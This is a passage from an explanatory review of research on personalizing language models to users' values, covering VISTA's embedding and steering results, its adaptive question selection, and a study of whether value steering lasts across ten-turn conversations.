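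VISTA's win on the World Values Survey is weaker evidence of personalization than it seems. VISTA was more accurate than a prompt containing the person's own answers even when it used the average user's embedding. Its hypernetwork had learned what people generally say from thousands of people's answers, and the prompt lacked that information. This advantage nearly vanished on contested questions, where knowing the individual should matter most.

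Both methods were also less accurate than giving everyone the most common answer to each question. That rule would have been right 73% of the time in this test, about eight points more than VISTA. The problem seems to lie mostly in how the embedding is passed to Llama. The value model by itself was right 78.9% of the time with the user's embedding and 72.7% without it, a gain of about six points. With Llama, the embedding improved accuracy by only 1.6 points.

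### A new questionnaire and new people

The researchers used PrimeX to test whether the method carries over to a new questionnaire. They didn't retrain the network that makes the embeddings, which had learned only from the World Values Survey, but they did train the hypernetwork on PrimeX answers from other participants. So only the embedding part of the system carried over.

Knowing the person helped only slightly, adding about two correct answers in a hundred. VISTA's population gain was 2.4 points. Its shuffled-user gain was 5.3 points, about twice the prompt's, but more than half of that came from a stranger's embedding lowering accuracy. For the value model alone, the population and shuffled-user gains were 1.8 and 2.0 points.

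That average combines larger changes in both directions. When the person disagreed with the majority, VISTA's accuracy was 11.2 points higher than with the average user's embedding. When the person agreed, it was 3.7 points lower, because steering sometimes pulled the model away from a correct answer. The small loss therefore falls on people with common views, who make up most of the data.

Xu and colleagues also found that the steering vectors for the World Values Survey varied most along a direction running from secular and liberal to religious and traditional. Position along this direction correlated at 0.49 with British respondents' combined score for loyalty, authority and purity on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which the system had never seen. This is encouraging evidence that the embedding captures something broader than one survey's wording. But Maria goes to Mass every Sunday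 and still thinks people should run their own lives. A system that relies heavily on one such direction could easily place her among people who would defer to a priest or doctor.

### From multiple choice to free text

Multiple-choice answers are much easier to score than written paragraphs, but they are much less like what a chatbot produces. For free text, the hypernetwork produces a soft prompt of 16 tokens instead of a steering vector. Xu and colleagues trained it on explanations that PrimeX participants had written for their opinions, then had Llama write opinions for 686 people who were not in the training data. A second model judged which side each text took.

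VISTA's texts matched the person's real opinion more often than texts from an unsteered model or any of the prompts, by 2.7 to 4.3 points. The gain over texts generated with the average user's embedding was only 1.2 points, so most of the advantage came from learning to write like a survey participant who takes a side. The unsteered model often listed pros and cons instead.

VISTA's texts did read better than the prompted model's. When the prompt contained a person's beliefs about the world, the model recited them in 78% of its texts, whatever the topic, compared with 0.9% for VISTA. One participant thought that retirement income was not the federal government's responsibility. The prompted model argued for a more active government and remarked that what happens in life isn't always meant to happen. VISTA wrote, "They have no business being involved in retirement income."

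Examples like this are uncommon. Among opinions that went against the majority, the person's own embedding moved the text to the correct side in 8.1% of cases and away from it in 5.7%. VISTA had also trained on these topics with other people, so the format and users in the test were new but the topics were not.

### Asking only the useful questions

Few users would answer 130 questions before asking for advice, so VISTA selects its questions one at a time. It uses the uncertainty in the user's embedding to generate 64 plausible versions of that user. For each remaining question, it estimates how much the answer would help predict the user's answers to the questions that matter, then selects the most informative one to ask next. It stops when the expected benefit of another question falls below a set fraction of the first question's expected benefit.

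On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions, or 6%, and kept 94% of the gain from using all of a person's available answers. One question gave 44% of the gain, and two gave 70%. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, never kept more than about 42%. On PrimeX, VISTA used a quarter of the available questions and kept only 62.5% of the gain, about the same as the standard method.

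These are shares of a small gain. VISTA's lead over the standard test was 1.65 points of accuracy, which implies that the full gain on the World Values Survey was only about three points. The gain may also come quickly because the system learns little about each person. If it gets most of what it can use from one or two answers, those answers probably place the user on a broad dimension such as religiosity. Eight questions chosen to sort people in general could miss Maria's unusual combination of views. Xu and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask more questions of people whose answers fit the usual pattern poorly.

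### Ten turns later

VISTA's tests all end with a single answer. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) examined whether steering toward a value lasts through a ten-turn conversation, including when the user pushes the other way. They wrote ten scenarios around two pairs of opposing values from Schwartz's circle.

| Values in conflict | Examples of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Self-direction and security | Leaving a stable job for freer but less predictable work; spending savings on a personal project |
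| Universalism and power | Sharing useful information with rival teams or keeping it; expanding a business despite the effect on the environment |

The assistants were Qwen3-14B and two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Another model played the user. The researchers steered the assistants in four ways:

- a standing instruction to favor a value
- the same instruction, with a reminder whenever a judge model noticed the assistant drifting
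- a fixed steering vector added to the activations
- a steering vector that became stronger when the activations pointed away from the value.

To track values, they trained a simple probe that estimates from a model's activations how strongly it is expressing each one. The score at turn t is

Aₜ = zₜ(a) − zₜ(b)

where z is the standardized estimate for each value in the pair. A positive score means that value a dominates.

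Without steering, all three assistants favored self-direction over security and universalism over power. These defaults largely determined which side prevailed when the assistant's instructions and the user conflicted. The side that matched the default prevailed on average in 39 of 48 combinations of model, method and values. This helps explain why Poole and Jahanbakhsh found self-enhancement values, such as power, hardest to match.

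Models that followed a specification at first often followed it less closely later in the conversation. In one test, the assistants were instructed to favor self-direction while the user pressed for security. Qwen's score was 2.10 on the first turn but between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. The larger Llama's score fell gradually from 1.13 to 0.40, and the smaller Llama's held steady. Some of Qwen's drop was unrelated to the instruction or the user's pressure, since its score also fell by 0.87 over an ordinary conversation with neither. Even so, testing only the first response would have greatly overstated the instruction's effect.

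A model could return to its default values even when the user and the instruction agreed. When both pushed the smaller Llama toward power, it moved that way for three or four turns, then drifted back to favoring universalism by the seventh.

Steering through activations resisted this drift better but could make the text incoherent. When Liscio and colleagues steered the smaller Llama toward security with a fixed vector, a judge's rating of its coherence fell from 93 to about 28 out of 100, because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Steering it toward self-direction didn't cause this problem. The adaptive versions delayed these failures but didn't prevent them. Drift is harder for a user to notice than repetition, since the responses stay fluent.

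The details are tentative because the probe estimates the four values with only moderate accuracy, and it is least accurate for power. The users were also simulated, and the researchers didn't check the scores against human judgments of the conversations.

The experiment also differs from personalization, where a user's specification and her messages will usually agree. When the instruction and the user's pressure agreed in the experiment, adding the instruction changed little for two of the three models. Maria's preference for self-direction also matches the defaults, so her profile might appear to last through a long conversation when the effect came mostly from the default. A user who puts security first would therefore be a much better test.

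A conflict could still arise if Maria's father had a bad fall and she sent ten messages asking only about his safety. If she was frightened for the moment, the chatbot would be right to hold firmly to her profile. If she had changed her mind about what matters most, it would be wrong to. A steering method can't distinguish these cases, but the chatbot might be able to by asking her.
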